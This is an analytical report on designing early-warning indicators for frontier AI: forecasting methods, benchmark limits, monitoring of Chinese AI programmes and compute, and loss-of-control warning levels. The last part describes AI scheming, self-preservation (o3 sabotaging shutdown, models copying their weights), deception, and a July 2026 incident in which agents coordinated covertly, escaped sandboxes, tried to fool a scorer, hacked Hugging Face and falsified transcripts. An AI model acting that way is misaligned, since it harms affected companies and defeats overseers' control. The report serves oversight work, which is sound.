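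The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure how informative each question is. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg et al., 2024), it interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and 3 superforecasters, people with unusually good records on short-term predictions. In interviews of about an hour, each person first estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) by 2100. They then named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would substantially change that estimate. These events, arranged by date, formed a tree with a new estimate at the end of each branch.

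McCaslin and colleagues turned the events into 75 questions precise enough for someone to settle later. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each one. The researchers used these quick judgments, along with rankings from other colleagues standing in for the experts, to choose a shorter list to study more carefully. They scored each question by how much its answer would change a forecaster's estimate on average, weighting by how likely each answer was. A question about a shocking event scores poorly if the event will almost certainly never happen, and so does a question about an event that is bound to happen, because nobody learns anything when it does.

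Each score is the percentage of the forecaster's total uncertainty that the answer would remove. The highest-scoring question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, scored 6.3 percent. A question about AI systems shutting many people out of voting, their bank accounts or other parts of ordinary life scored 3.6 percent. The best of ten popular questions from public forecasting sites scored 0.28 percent. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference. The difference for later dates was similar in size but not statistically significant.

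The comparison is good evidence for interviewing experts before writing an indicator list, but the rankings are shaky. Only four to six experts rated each question, and the quick ratings had evidently eliminated some good ones. A question about AI systems making purchases on their own, which the researchers had picked at random from the lower half of the quick ratings, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

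A more basic problem is that the scores measure which events would change forecasters' minds, and these may not be the events that precede a disaster. Many of the highest-scoring events are themselves disasters. The exclusion question, for example, requires AI systems to do something as serious as keeping 5 percent of a country's voting-age citizens from a national election. By then it would be late for a strategic warning. A warning unit using this method should ask interviewees for events that would leave time to act, and score each event on lead time as well as information.

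On average, the experts put the chance of extinction at about 17 percent and the superforecasters put it at 0.25 percent. The two groups also found different evidence informative. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a similar divide in a related study. Worried participants mostly wanted to know whether researchers could make AI reliably follow human intentions, while skeptics would respond to lethal technologies and demonstrations of harm. A unit that chose only the signs its own analysts found persuasive might fail to persuade skeptical officials.

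The same indicator can give analysts reason to raise or lower a risk estimate. When the Forecasting Research Institute summarized the study online, a reader asked why a small AI disaster should raise the estimated risk, since it might frighten governments into acting. The researchers replied that the sample was tiny, and that worried participants in their related study had lowered their estimates when asked about deadlier incidents, mostly for the reason the reader gave. Analysts can avoid some of this confusion by estimating the danger and the government's likely response separately.

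The full process is expensive, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest shorter interviews that produce only one or two questions each. *Conditional Trees* (2024), a page on the public forecasting site Metaculus, pairs each of four of the most informative questions with the question about extinction. A warning unit could follow the public's answers there at almost no cost while developing its own list.

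### How much one sign should change an estimate

Analysts need a rule for updating their estimates when a sign appears. The following numbers are illustrative and say nothing about the real odds.

Suppose analysts consider two scenarios, fast and slow AI progress, and give the fast one a 20 percent chance. Their indicator is confirmation by outside testers that an AI agent has completed a three-week software project alone. They estimate a 60 percent chance of seeing this by a certain date in the fast scenario and a 15 percent chance in the slow one.

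Analysts can picture 100 equally likely futures, 20 with fast AI progress and 80 with slow progress. The sign appears in 12 of the fast futures (60 percent) and 12 of the slow ones (15 percent). If the sign appears, the analysts must be in one of these 24 futures, half of which are fast, so their estimate of the chance of fast progress should rise from 20 to 50 percent.

The same calculation in odds is easier to repeat:

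new odds = old odds × (chance of the sign if fast ÷ chance of the sign if slow)

The odds of the fast scenario start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. The sign is four times as likely in that scenario, so seeing it raises the odds to 0.25 × 4 = 1, or a probability of 50 percent. If the date passes without the sign, the estimate should fall to about 11 percent.

Now suppose a second sign appears, a company's report that AI writes nearly all its code. It too has a 60 percent chance under the fast scenario and 15 percent under the slow one. This sign should raise the odds of the fast scenario by less than a factor of four, because both signs depend on the same skill. Even in a slow future, where models are good at programming and poor at original research, a company with an agent that can finish a three-week project probably uses AI to write most of its code. Multiplying the odds by four again would raise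 the estimate to 80 percent, which would be correct only if the two signs were unrelated within each scenario.

Suppose that once the project sign has appeared, the code sign has a 90 percent chance of appearing in the fast scenario and a 60 percent chance in the slow one. The code sign is then only one and a half times as likely in the fast scenario as in the slow one, so seeing it should raise the estimated probability of the fast scenario from 50 to 60 percent.

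| What the analysts have seen | Fast futures left | Slow futures left | Chance of the fast scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Project sign | 12 | 12 | 50% |
| Both signs, if unrelated | 7.2 | 1.8 | 80% |
| Both signs, if related | 10.8 | 7.2 | 60% |
| Project sign, but the related code sign fails to appear | 1.2 | 4.8 | 20% |

When two signs usually appear together, the absence of one is good evidence that the other was misleading. In the bottom row of this example, that absence returns the estimate to where it started.

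The chance of seeing the sign in the slow scenario is the number most worth debating. If it were 30 percent instead of 15, the project sign would raise the estimate only to 33 percent. People who find a sign alarming tend to focus on how well it fits the fast scenario and forget to ask how often it would appear in the slow one.

Real signs will usually be weaker than the invented project sign, which would remove about 16 percent of the uncertainty by McCaslin and colleagues' measure. That is about two and a half times the score of the best question in their study, though they were asking about a much more distant outcome. They also tried to account for related signs by asking superforecasters to judge all 16 combinations of four events. With ten events there would be 1,024 combinations. A small unit would do better to group related signs and be reluctant to treat a second sign from the same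 group as strong new evidence.

### Time horizons have reached a ceiling

METR's time horizon is an obvious candidate indicator for the fast scenario because it expresses AI ability in human working time, which officials can understand. According to Sarma and colleagues, METR estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take people nearly five hours, with a success rate of about 50%.

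Five months later, the measure was close to its upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in its May 2026 update, reports a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. A two-week software project takes a person about 80 working hours, five times that limit, so the measure becomes unreliable well before it could show that the first RAND trigger had occurred. Analysts should record such a result as "at least 16 hours" and not extrapolate from it.

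METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Anyone tracking only these estimates could have mistaken the correction for a slowdown in AI progress. Keeping the underlying results as well would prevent this mistake.

Longer tasks would raise the ceiling, but timing experts on them would be expensive. Three experts on each of 20 two-week projects would work 4,800 hours in total, which would cost $480,000 at $100 an hour, before any models were tested. A government could afford this more easily than a non-profit. But the work would take months, and by the time it was finished the best models might already be close to the new ceiling.

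Ordinary tests saturate in the same way when the leading models all score near the top. MMLU, a test of expert knowledge in 57 subjects, was meant to be difficult when it appeared in 2020, and GPT-3 scored about 43 percent. By 2023 GPT-4 had reached 86 percent, close to the experts' score of around 90. Many later models scored in the high 80s, so the test could barely distinguish between them. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier in 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated that September. RAND's table had used FrontierMath as an example of a test that models were still far from passing.

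A unit can prepare for saturation by deciding in advance when to retire a test, perhaps once the best model scores above 80 percent, and by having a harder one ready. The unit should run both tests for a while so that analysts can compare the results.

### Companies' reports of automated research

Research automation is probably the best early sign of the fast scenario, because it is what would accelerate progress. It is also the hardest sign for outsiders to check. Companies hold the useful records, which Sarma and colleagues list as the number and length of experiments agents run, the share of code agents write, their error rates and the kinds of problems researchers give them.

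Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of its research Claude led. This may be a sensible way to classify a large amount of work, but it leaves no part of the measurement independent of the company. If Anthropic changed its rating model or its definition of "leads," an outsider would have trouble distinguishing the effect of that change from a real change in research.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Whether this work counts as automated depends on how much help each task needed.

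Companies' incentives can distort the figures in either direction. A company raising money may want investors to believe that its models are speeding up research, while one facing new regulation may prefer a low estimate. Honest staff can also be mistaken. In a METR trial published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they used AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have since improved, so the 19 percent figure is dated, but the gap between belief and measurement is a good reason not to rely on employee surveys.

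Independent tests can check part of the claim. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original researchers rejected both results. Two cases can't establish much, but they suggest that analysts should record engineering and research judgment separately. A sharp rise in AI-written code would be weak evidence for the fast scenario if people still made all the difficult choices.

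If a company stops publishing its figures, analysts should record that too. The company may have changed its communications policy, or the number may have become embarrassing. In either case, the unit has lost one of its indicators.

### Cyber skill as an early sign

*Cybersecurity as an early indicator of frontier AI capabilities*, a July 2026 briefing paper from the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence, proposes that new capabilities may become visible in cyber work before they appear in benchmarks. This is plausible because breaking into a network requires an agent to find a weakness, write working code and recover from its mistakes over many steps, skills that are useful in other work. Success is also easy to verify, since the agent either gets in or doesn't. Defenders also see real attacks, which gives analysts some evidence that doesn't come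 from the model's developer.

People still disagree about what recent results from the same models mean. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded its earlier trends. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that such results follow long-term trends and don't reflect a sudden jump. The Forum represents frontier companies, which have an interest in sounding calm, but the argument could still be right, since a result can exceed one trend line and fall on another. This is another reason to choose a trend line in advance.

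Difficult tests are in short supply here too. The Frontier Model Forum reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used cyber test. CyBench cannot measure improvement beyond that level.

Cyber skill may also be a weaker indicator of other abilities than supporters of the measure hope. Companies train models heavily on programming, so a model could become excellent at hacking while remaining mediocre at biology or business planning. A rise in cyber skill is therefore strong evidence of a cyber danger but only moderate evidence that the fast scenario has begun.

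All three leading candidate indicators depend on programming. METR measures software tasks, much of the reported research automation is coding, and hacking is largely work with code. If all three rise together, they may provide little more evidence than one would alone, as in the worked example. An indicator list for the fast scenario needs at least one indicator from outside programming, such as success in choosing worthwhile experiments or solving unfamiliar scientific problems.

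### When companies train for the test

Once a test score affects sales or regulation, companies have a reason to raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure. Sometimes the test questions end up in the training data. When researchers hid one of the answer choices in MMLU questions, GPT-4 correctly supplied it 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions before.

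Companies can also choose what to submit. Meta sent LM Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation that differed substantially from the one it released. FrontierMath had a different weakness, because OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. A warning unit could not have ruled out that OpenAI misused its access, although the access alone doesn't prove that it did.

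A unit must publish its criteria while keeping its test questions secret. For example, it can announce that it will test agents on unfamiliar two-week projects, and what success rate would change its estimate, without revealing the projects. It should also test the model the company actually uses, write new questions regularly, and pay for them itself.

### A starting list

The table applies the procedure to the fast scenario. The entries are suggestions, and analysts would still have to set the thresholds.

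| What to watch | Would favor the fast scenario | Would count against it | Who checks | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long software projects | Agents reliably finish private projects of two weeks or more | Success stays low on long projects despite better scores on short ones | Government evaluators | Every major model version |
| Research automation | AI leads more of the work, and useful results per unit of computing power rise | AI writes more code but the pace of results doesn't change | Company staff, with outside checks of the records | Monthly |
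| Research judgment | Specialists accept agents' answers to unpublished questions | Specialists keep rejecting them for the same reasons | Outside scientists | Twice a year |
| Cyber skill | Agents break into defended test networks, and other abilities rise too | Cyber skill rises alone | Government evaluators and cyber defenders | Every major model version |
| Returns on larger training runs | Models improve on unfamiliar tasks as spending rises | Familiar scores rise but unfamiliar tasks remain difficult | Evaluators, using companies' cost data | After each large run |

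## Watching foreign AI programmes

One warning problem for a frontier AI unit is that a rival state may gain a decisive military or economic capability first, perhaps by building it in secret. This is the closest of the unit's subjects to traditional intelligence work. Most of the published work on it concerns China.

### The Georgetown watchboard

CSET's prototype watchboard appears to be the first explicit attempt to apply indications and warning to advanced AI. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team built it using only public information, much of it in Chinese. Hannas had been the CIA's senior expert on open-source analysis of China.

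The team wanted to know who in China was working toward "general AI" and what steps they were taking. It defined general AI as software that can act autonomously and effectively in unfamiliar situations. It avoided the term AGI because people associate it with human-level intelligence and even consciousness, and a system could be powerful without resembling a human mind. The definition suits a warning unit for the same reason. But it sets no threshold for when a system qualifies, and the team acknowledged that nobody knew how to measure progress toward general AI.

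The team tracked three research paths named in China's 2017 national AI plan. Machine learning, the mainstream approach, trains large models on large amounts of data. Brain-inspired AI copies the structure or methods of biological brains, and its most ambitious version would simulate a whole brain. Brain-computer interfaces connect people's brains to machines, in the hope that the combination will eventually be more capable than either.

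The team began the database with about 30 organizations it had chosen by hand. It then added Chinese speakers at AGI conferences since 2009, scientists at brain-inspired AI institutes, and authors found through keyword searches of Chinese journals. Analysts could then draw networks showing who worked where, who wrote papers together and who cited whom.

The team planned a list of 100 to 200 Chinese and English search terms, including the names of selected scientists. Software would regularly search for these terms in the database, a large collection of scientific papers, and news and websites, and would alert an analyst to any match. Analysts also had separate lists of indicators to watch for, such as bigger budgets, new buildings, concentrations of computing power, recruitment of foreign specialists and the disappearance of important researchers. None of these indicators had a numerical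 threshold, so an alert meant only that someone should take a look.

The team's own account of a failure is the best evidence of how such a system might perform. In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the technology company Huawei and a Wuhan development zone announced a platform for general AI. A new AI computing center opened in Wuhan the same month. Hannas and colleagues missed both events at the time. They had already noticed a $10.2 million brain-mapping grant to a Wuhan scientist, almost 90 times the average for the related projects they were tracking, but had set it aside as an outlier. In Grabo's military cases, too, the revealing item arrived early and looked unimportant.

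They asked for a permanent team of eleven, including six Chinese linguists, and thought that no intelligence agency was suited to run it. CSET's follow-up study, *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), warned that its labor-intensive methods were not sustainable without a national programme. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) reported that the United States and its allies still lacked a reliable system for tracking Chinese AI. Permanent monitoring had apparently never begun.

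### The surprise of January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on many reasoning tests. A week later Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. Many Western observers had thought Chinese companies were much further behind.

DeepSeek had been open about its work and aims. It published a technical report and the weights for its V2 model in May 2024, and did the same for V3, the model underlying R1, in late December. Its Hugging Face page described the company as dedicated to making AGI a reality. The watchboard's indicators included such statements of intent, and "AGI" was one of its search terms. DeepSeek could not have been on the original list of organizations because it was founded only in 2023, but a working system with good news searches would probably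 have found it well before January 2025.

Even finding DeepSeek would not have been enough to warn anyone. The watchboard tracked who was working toward general AI but did not measure how good their models were, so DeepSeek would have been one name among dozens. Ranking those names by state backing or number of papers would have pushed it down the list, because a small private company publishes far fewer papers than Peking University, and the Wuhan project had much more visible state support.

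Somebody had to test DeepSeek's models to learn how good they were. Government evaluators could have downloaded V3 in December and had preliminary results before R1 appeared. Regular testing since V2 might have given officials eight months' notice that the gap was narrowing. Testing might also have reduced the panic, since CAISI later found several DeepSeek models less capable than leading American ones.

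An earlier commercial sign was that High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had bought about 10,000 advanced Nvidia chips before American export controls took effect in October 2022. An analyst searching scientific papers would have had little reason to notice a hedge fund, and one who did could reasonably have assumed it wanted the chips for trading.

The attention to brain-inspired research was reasonable but had mixed results. In a 2020 survey by Hannas and colleagues, 74 percent of Chinese AI researchers expected such research to lead to AGI. For the 2023 study, CSET collected 850 papers from 2018 to 2022 on topics it considered precursors to AGI, which helped show that much of this research was concentrated in Beijing, with Wuhan as a possible testing ground. But language models, the technology behind the surprise, were "not a specific focus" of this follow-up, even though the original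 watchboard had covered large ones from the Chinese companies Baidu and Alibaba.

An analyst watching only language models would miss work such as the "social simulator" that researchers are building in Wuhan. Software agents learn by interacting with a simulated city, and officials could also use the simulator to govern the real one. Hannas and colleagues think this work could matter far more than DeepSeek's, but they offer little evidence of what the simulator can do, so it is better to keep watching the project than to issue a warning about it.

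### Chips, power, buildings and people

A large programme also leaves traces outside scientific journals because it needs chips, and chip makers and distributors normally keep sales records. Barnett notes that smuggled chips may leave no formal records, in which case investigators who follow payments or shipments would not find them. A state that expects international restrictions might also stockpile chips.

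*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would draw about 130 megawatts of electricity. A site of that size usually needs new power lines and substations, which analysts can look for along with contracts and building permits. Its operators could avoid the public grid by generating their own power, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply enough.

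Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so the building needs a lot of cooling equipment. Epoch AI's researchers count and measure the cooling fans in satellite images to estimate how much power a data center uses. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, the true cooling capacity can be as little as half or as much as twice their estimate. A site estimated at 100 megawatts could therefore hold from about 40,000 to 150,000 H100s. The researchers also can't tell from the fans whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

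People may reveal a secret AI project before its equipment does. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that a data center requires researchers, operators, ventilation technicians, hardware vendors and many others, any of whom might talk. Barnett adds that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them without anyone noticing.

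The classic sign of a secret programme is a scientist who stops publishing, as some American physicists did when work on the atomic bomb began. This sign is harder to use for Chinese AI because many Chinese names look identical in the Latin alphabet. CSET's team could not match 30 percent of the first authors in English-language publications to their names in Chinese characters, and analysts can't tell whether someone has stopped publishing if they can't identify that person. Scientists also stop publishing because they become managers or join companies that keep their results from competitors. Ten specialists in one field who all stop in the same year and move to the same city would be much better evidence than one scientist who stops.

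### How large a project could stay hidden

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones are harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. The estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the site, for example by putting it underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power.

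They also report that Epoch AI, using public information, had traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, or 78 percent, to the companies that own them. But it had identified the facilities housing only 15 percent. It had looked only for large, visible sites, so a government with spies and better satellites should do considerably better. Still, hundreds of thousands to millions of chips had no known owner.

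More optimistic figures come from discussions of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A*, an article about it, reports an estimate that the two governments could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox say that about 99 percent of AI computing power is in large data centers that countries could declare. These figures describe what governments could find if they cooperated and had access to chip makers' customer records. They are compatible with Epoch AI's 15 percent, which is the share that outsiders had located.

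*Additional research for Plan A* estimates that if China began diverting chips to a hidden project a year before such an agreement, it could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 percent range) without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. This assumes that both countries carry out their plans competently. Even a small share can be a lot of computing power. If all of the 20.2 million chips were equally powerful, the range would correspond to about 20,000 to 280,000 of them. The same percentages would mean more chips by the time of the scenario's agreement, because the world will have many more by then.

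A warning unit should not simply adopt this range. Unambiguous evidence is a high standard, suited to accusing another country of breaking an agreement, and a unit could warn of a suspicious site long before meeting that standard. But no such agreement exists, so a unit today has no inspectors and much poorer records.

Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open ones. This is probably right for a race to build the strongest general model, which takes enormous computing power. It is less reassuring about a project that starts with stolen weights or is meant to develop only one dangerous capability.

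DeepSeek could have done the final training run for its V3 model in a building too small for satellites to identify reliably. The company reported using 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which would draw less than 3 megawatts if each used as much power as an H100. The chip count doesn't cover earlier experiments, and V3 was catching up with models that others had already built.

More efficient chips will make the problem harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the annual improvement in chips' performance per watt at a factor of about 1.6. At that rate, computing power that now takes 130 megawatts would take 10 megawatts in about five and a half years, even without better algorithms.

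### What China is trying to build

Analysts disagree about whether China's leaders are making a determined push for AGI or mainly want useful AI throughout the economy. The disagreement affects how a warning unit would interpret a new data center or research institute.

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that the Chinese state is pursuing AGI. China's 2017 national plan called for research on general AI. In 2020 Beijing's city government and the science ministry backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and in 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI." Shanghai announced its own AGI programme in April 2025. That August the central government issued its "AI+" plan, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson argues that the leadership sees advanced research and wide use of AI as parts of one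 strategy, because useful products bring money and political support while research brings independence from foreign technology.

Much of the same evidence is also consistent with China prioritizing applied use. The AI+ plan is largely about putting AI into science, industry, consumer products and public administration. At a meeting in June 2025, the industry ministry discussed how to use large models to modernize manufacturing. CSET found far more routine applied research than the advanced work it was looking for, and it excluded thousands of papers on subjects such as self-driving cars, drones and facial recognition. Its collection therefore shows that Chinese scientists were working on possible precursors to AGI, but not that China gave this work priority.

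Translation adds to the uncertainty. The Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, which includes ordinary chatbots. Johnson cites a competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of "general artificial intelligence," which attracted more than 120 enterprises. Its organizers also opened a center for integrating general AI with industry. These activities sound more like business promotion than efforts to build superhuman AI.

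Johnson's case is strongest where officials created institutions specifically to work on AGI, and weaker where he infers the goal from general language. For example, he argues that a 2018 speech by Xi Jinping presupposed AGI ambitions, although Xi did not use the term. Overall, the evidence suggests that China is pursuing both aims, but policy documents can't show which it would prioritize if it had too few chips for both. Information about how much computing power goes to training frontier models and how much to running existing ones would be more useful than more speeches.

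A unit should also keep its warnings about capabilities independent of this dispute. Intentions matter more for judging whether a government would use a dangerous capability, hide it or agree to limits.

### When analysts expect a race

In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs later showed it had very few. Hannas and colleagues cite this "missile gap" as a reason to monitor China carefully, since good data can prevent a panic. CSET adds that hiding research can start a cycle in which each country assumes the worst and hides more of its own work.

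Yet the watchboard's successful trial shows how expectations can fill gaps in the evidence. The team wanted to know whether Xiamen University had resumed an AGI project it once hosted. They found a new AI institute, papers written with large technology companies, professors who mentioned AGI, and conference slides on how to define AGI by the dean of humanities and colleagues. They found no "hot" AGI programme, but called this "likely a distinction without a difference." A large university department doing ordinary AI research would probably have produced most of the same signs.

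The indicator list has a similar weakness. It counts both public statements about AGI and the disappearance of researchers or whole lines of research as signs. Hannas and colleagues called the list a first attempt and meant it to direct analysts' attention, so including both does no harm at the search stage. But analysts would be wrong to raise their estimate of the danger both when scientists talk about AGI and when they stop.

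Analysts can protect themselves by writing down the ordinary explanation next to the alarming one, along with something they could check:

| Sign | If a secret race is under way | If it is not | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several researchers stop publishing | They have joined a hidden project | They have taken company jobs | Whether they moved to the same place at the same time |
| A large data center appears | It will train a decisive new model | It will serve existing customers | Whether its operator sells computing power to others |
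| A company buys more chips than it seems to need | It is supplying a state project | It fears new export controls or plans to resell them | Where the chips are installed |
| A city funds "general AI" | It is carrying out a national plan for AGI | It is subsidizing chatbots and factory software | What the funded projects have built |

The 2022 study had a "red teamer," Helen Toner, to challenge its reasoning, and a permanent unit should have one too. That person would also have to challenge reassuring assumptions. In 2024, an analyst who was sure that export controls had left Chinese companies far behind could easily have dismissed DeepSeek's published results as exaggerated. Downloading and testing the model would have settled much of the question.

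## Watching for loss of control

Loss of control would show mostly in what a model does while it works, whereas foreign programmes leave traces in power lines, purchase records and scientific journals. Analysts therefore need a list of behaviors to watch for. The Institute for Security and Technology published one on 19 February 2026. (The cover gives only the month. The day comes from a co-author's mention of "today's paper" in the institute's blog post *Something Mysterious Is Happening*.) The list came from four closed meetings in 2025 with frontier companies, safety researchers and policy experts.

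The institute expects a gradual slide. Its *Q&A* about the paper gives the example of a model that first withholds information, then misleads people, and then acts against their intentions, while appearing normal most of the time.

### The seven indicators

| Indicator | What the model does | An example from the institute's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend while appearing to comply | Models acted covertly more often when they did not think they were in a test |
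| Manipulation | Singles out people it can influence, or works with other AI systems to get around controls | Models learned to target the 2 percent of users who were easiest to sway and behaved well with the rest |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs in people by lying or leaving out important facts | A coding assistant deleted a live database, invented over 4,000 user records to hide this, and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible |
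| Self-preserving behavior | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtains access, data or human help beyond its authorization | Models copied what they believed were their own weights to another server |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training | A game-playing agent had always found the coin at the right-hand end, so it ran past the coin when researchers moved it |
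| Model and behavior drift | Gradually loses its safety properties in use or, in a feared future version, modifies its own training | ChatGPT's behavior changed over time |

The evidence is uneven. The study of ChatGPT compared versions released months apart, so OpenAI may have caused the changes by updating the model. The institute labeled none of its eleven cases as unauthorized resource acquisition, which turned out to be the clearest indicator in July. It filed the copied weights under scheming and self-preservation.

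### The warning levels

The institute modeled its levels on public scales such as Britain's terrorism threat levels. A "production" incident is one that happens in real use, outside research and testing.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or production |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated production incidents, or several research findings on the same indicator; any behavior in real use is sporadic |
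| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or behaviors that were once rare becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
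| 5, emergency | Control and containment have failed, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring at scale; and/or a system has pursued misaligned goals on its own, with effects cascading across connected systems or critical infrastructure |

The purpose is to let companies and officials agree on responses before a threshold is crossed. In February the institute took no position on which level the world had reached.

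### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in is the best available test of the scheme, because OpenAI and outside investigators have published detailed accounts of it.

In May, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. Its agents worked in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, but they shared a service for installing software. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this service on 12 May, asking other agents to upload it. Others found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. By 26 May some agents had also found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the internet access at about that time.

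On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity. Staff traced the activity to agents taking a cyber test and found that the agents were using a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the service. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew the agents had used, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders handling the outage still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

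The test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of data as proof. Some tasks are impossible, which its designers did not intend. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on a new message board they set up on 8 July.

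*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents then used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how to produce the hidden strings, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They organized large projects to fool it, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack did not help them, because OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they expected.

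Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained credentials for several internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, after agents had turned back to its own network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI connected the two events the next day. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, also took part, running with reduced safeguards.

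The outside investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. This is unusually good evidence, but OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could cover and could remove non-public information. The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, which they described as often unreliable.

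### Which level the break-in meets

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a follow-up dated 6 August, rated the break-in and two other sets of incidents at Level 2. Anthropic had found that its models broke into three organizations during tests that were supposed to have no internet access. AISI had recorded 17 unauthorized actions in its own cyber tests. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

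The institute chose Level 2 because the behavior had reached real systems and all the incidents involved unauthorized resource acquisition. These are good reasons for a rating of at least 2, but they don't explain why it shouldn't be higher. The institute found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, which meets one of the criteria for Level 3, and three in AISI's worst case, which meets one of the criteria for Level 4.

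The reports of 26 August strengthen the case for Level 4. They show agents working together to get around security controls. This falls under the institute's definition of manipulation and brings the Hugging Face total to three. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, which looks like strategic concealment. Hugging Face also suffered measurable harm. Such incidents were not widespread, but the agents clearly operated outside their limits and undermined safety mechanisms. The "and/or" before that criterion suggests it could be enough alone, so Level 4 fits the text best.

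The agents were taking a test, so the incident could be Level 1 if "production" describes how a company is using the model. The institute applied the word to the systems the agents reached, which makes more sense here because Hugging Face's servers were real. Level 5 would be too high because Hugging Face shut the agents out and OpenAI later stopped using the research model, although the agents did pursue a misaligned goal on their own and the effects spread from one company to another.

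But Level 4 may be less serious than its name suggests. The institute classed the database deletion as deception, self-preserving behavior and scheming. The case therefore had three indicators, as well as concealment and measurable harm, in a real business. By the same reading it would also reach Level 4, although the institute described it as isolated and quickly contained. The criteria need some measure of how much harm occurred.

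They also combine the seriousness of one incident with how common such incidents have become, which a warning unit should rate separately. One way to rate seriousness is to grade loss of control by severity and persistence, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research do. The break-in would probably rank low on their scale because people contained it within days. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses three severity classes to guide the response after an AI system has begun operating outside human control. Both approaches suit emergency planners, but a warning unit also has to consider what an incident shows about future ones, and it can learn a great deal from a break-in that did limited damage.

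### Whether the list can still discriminate

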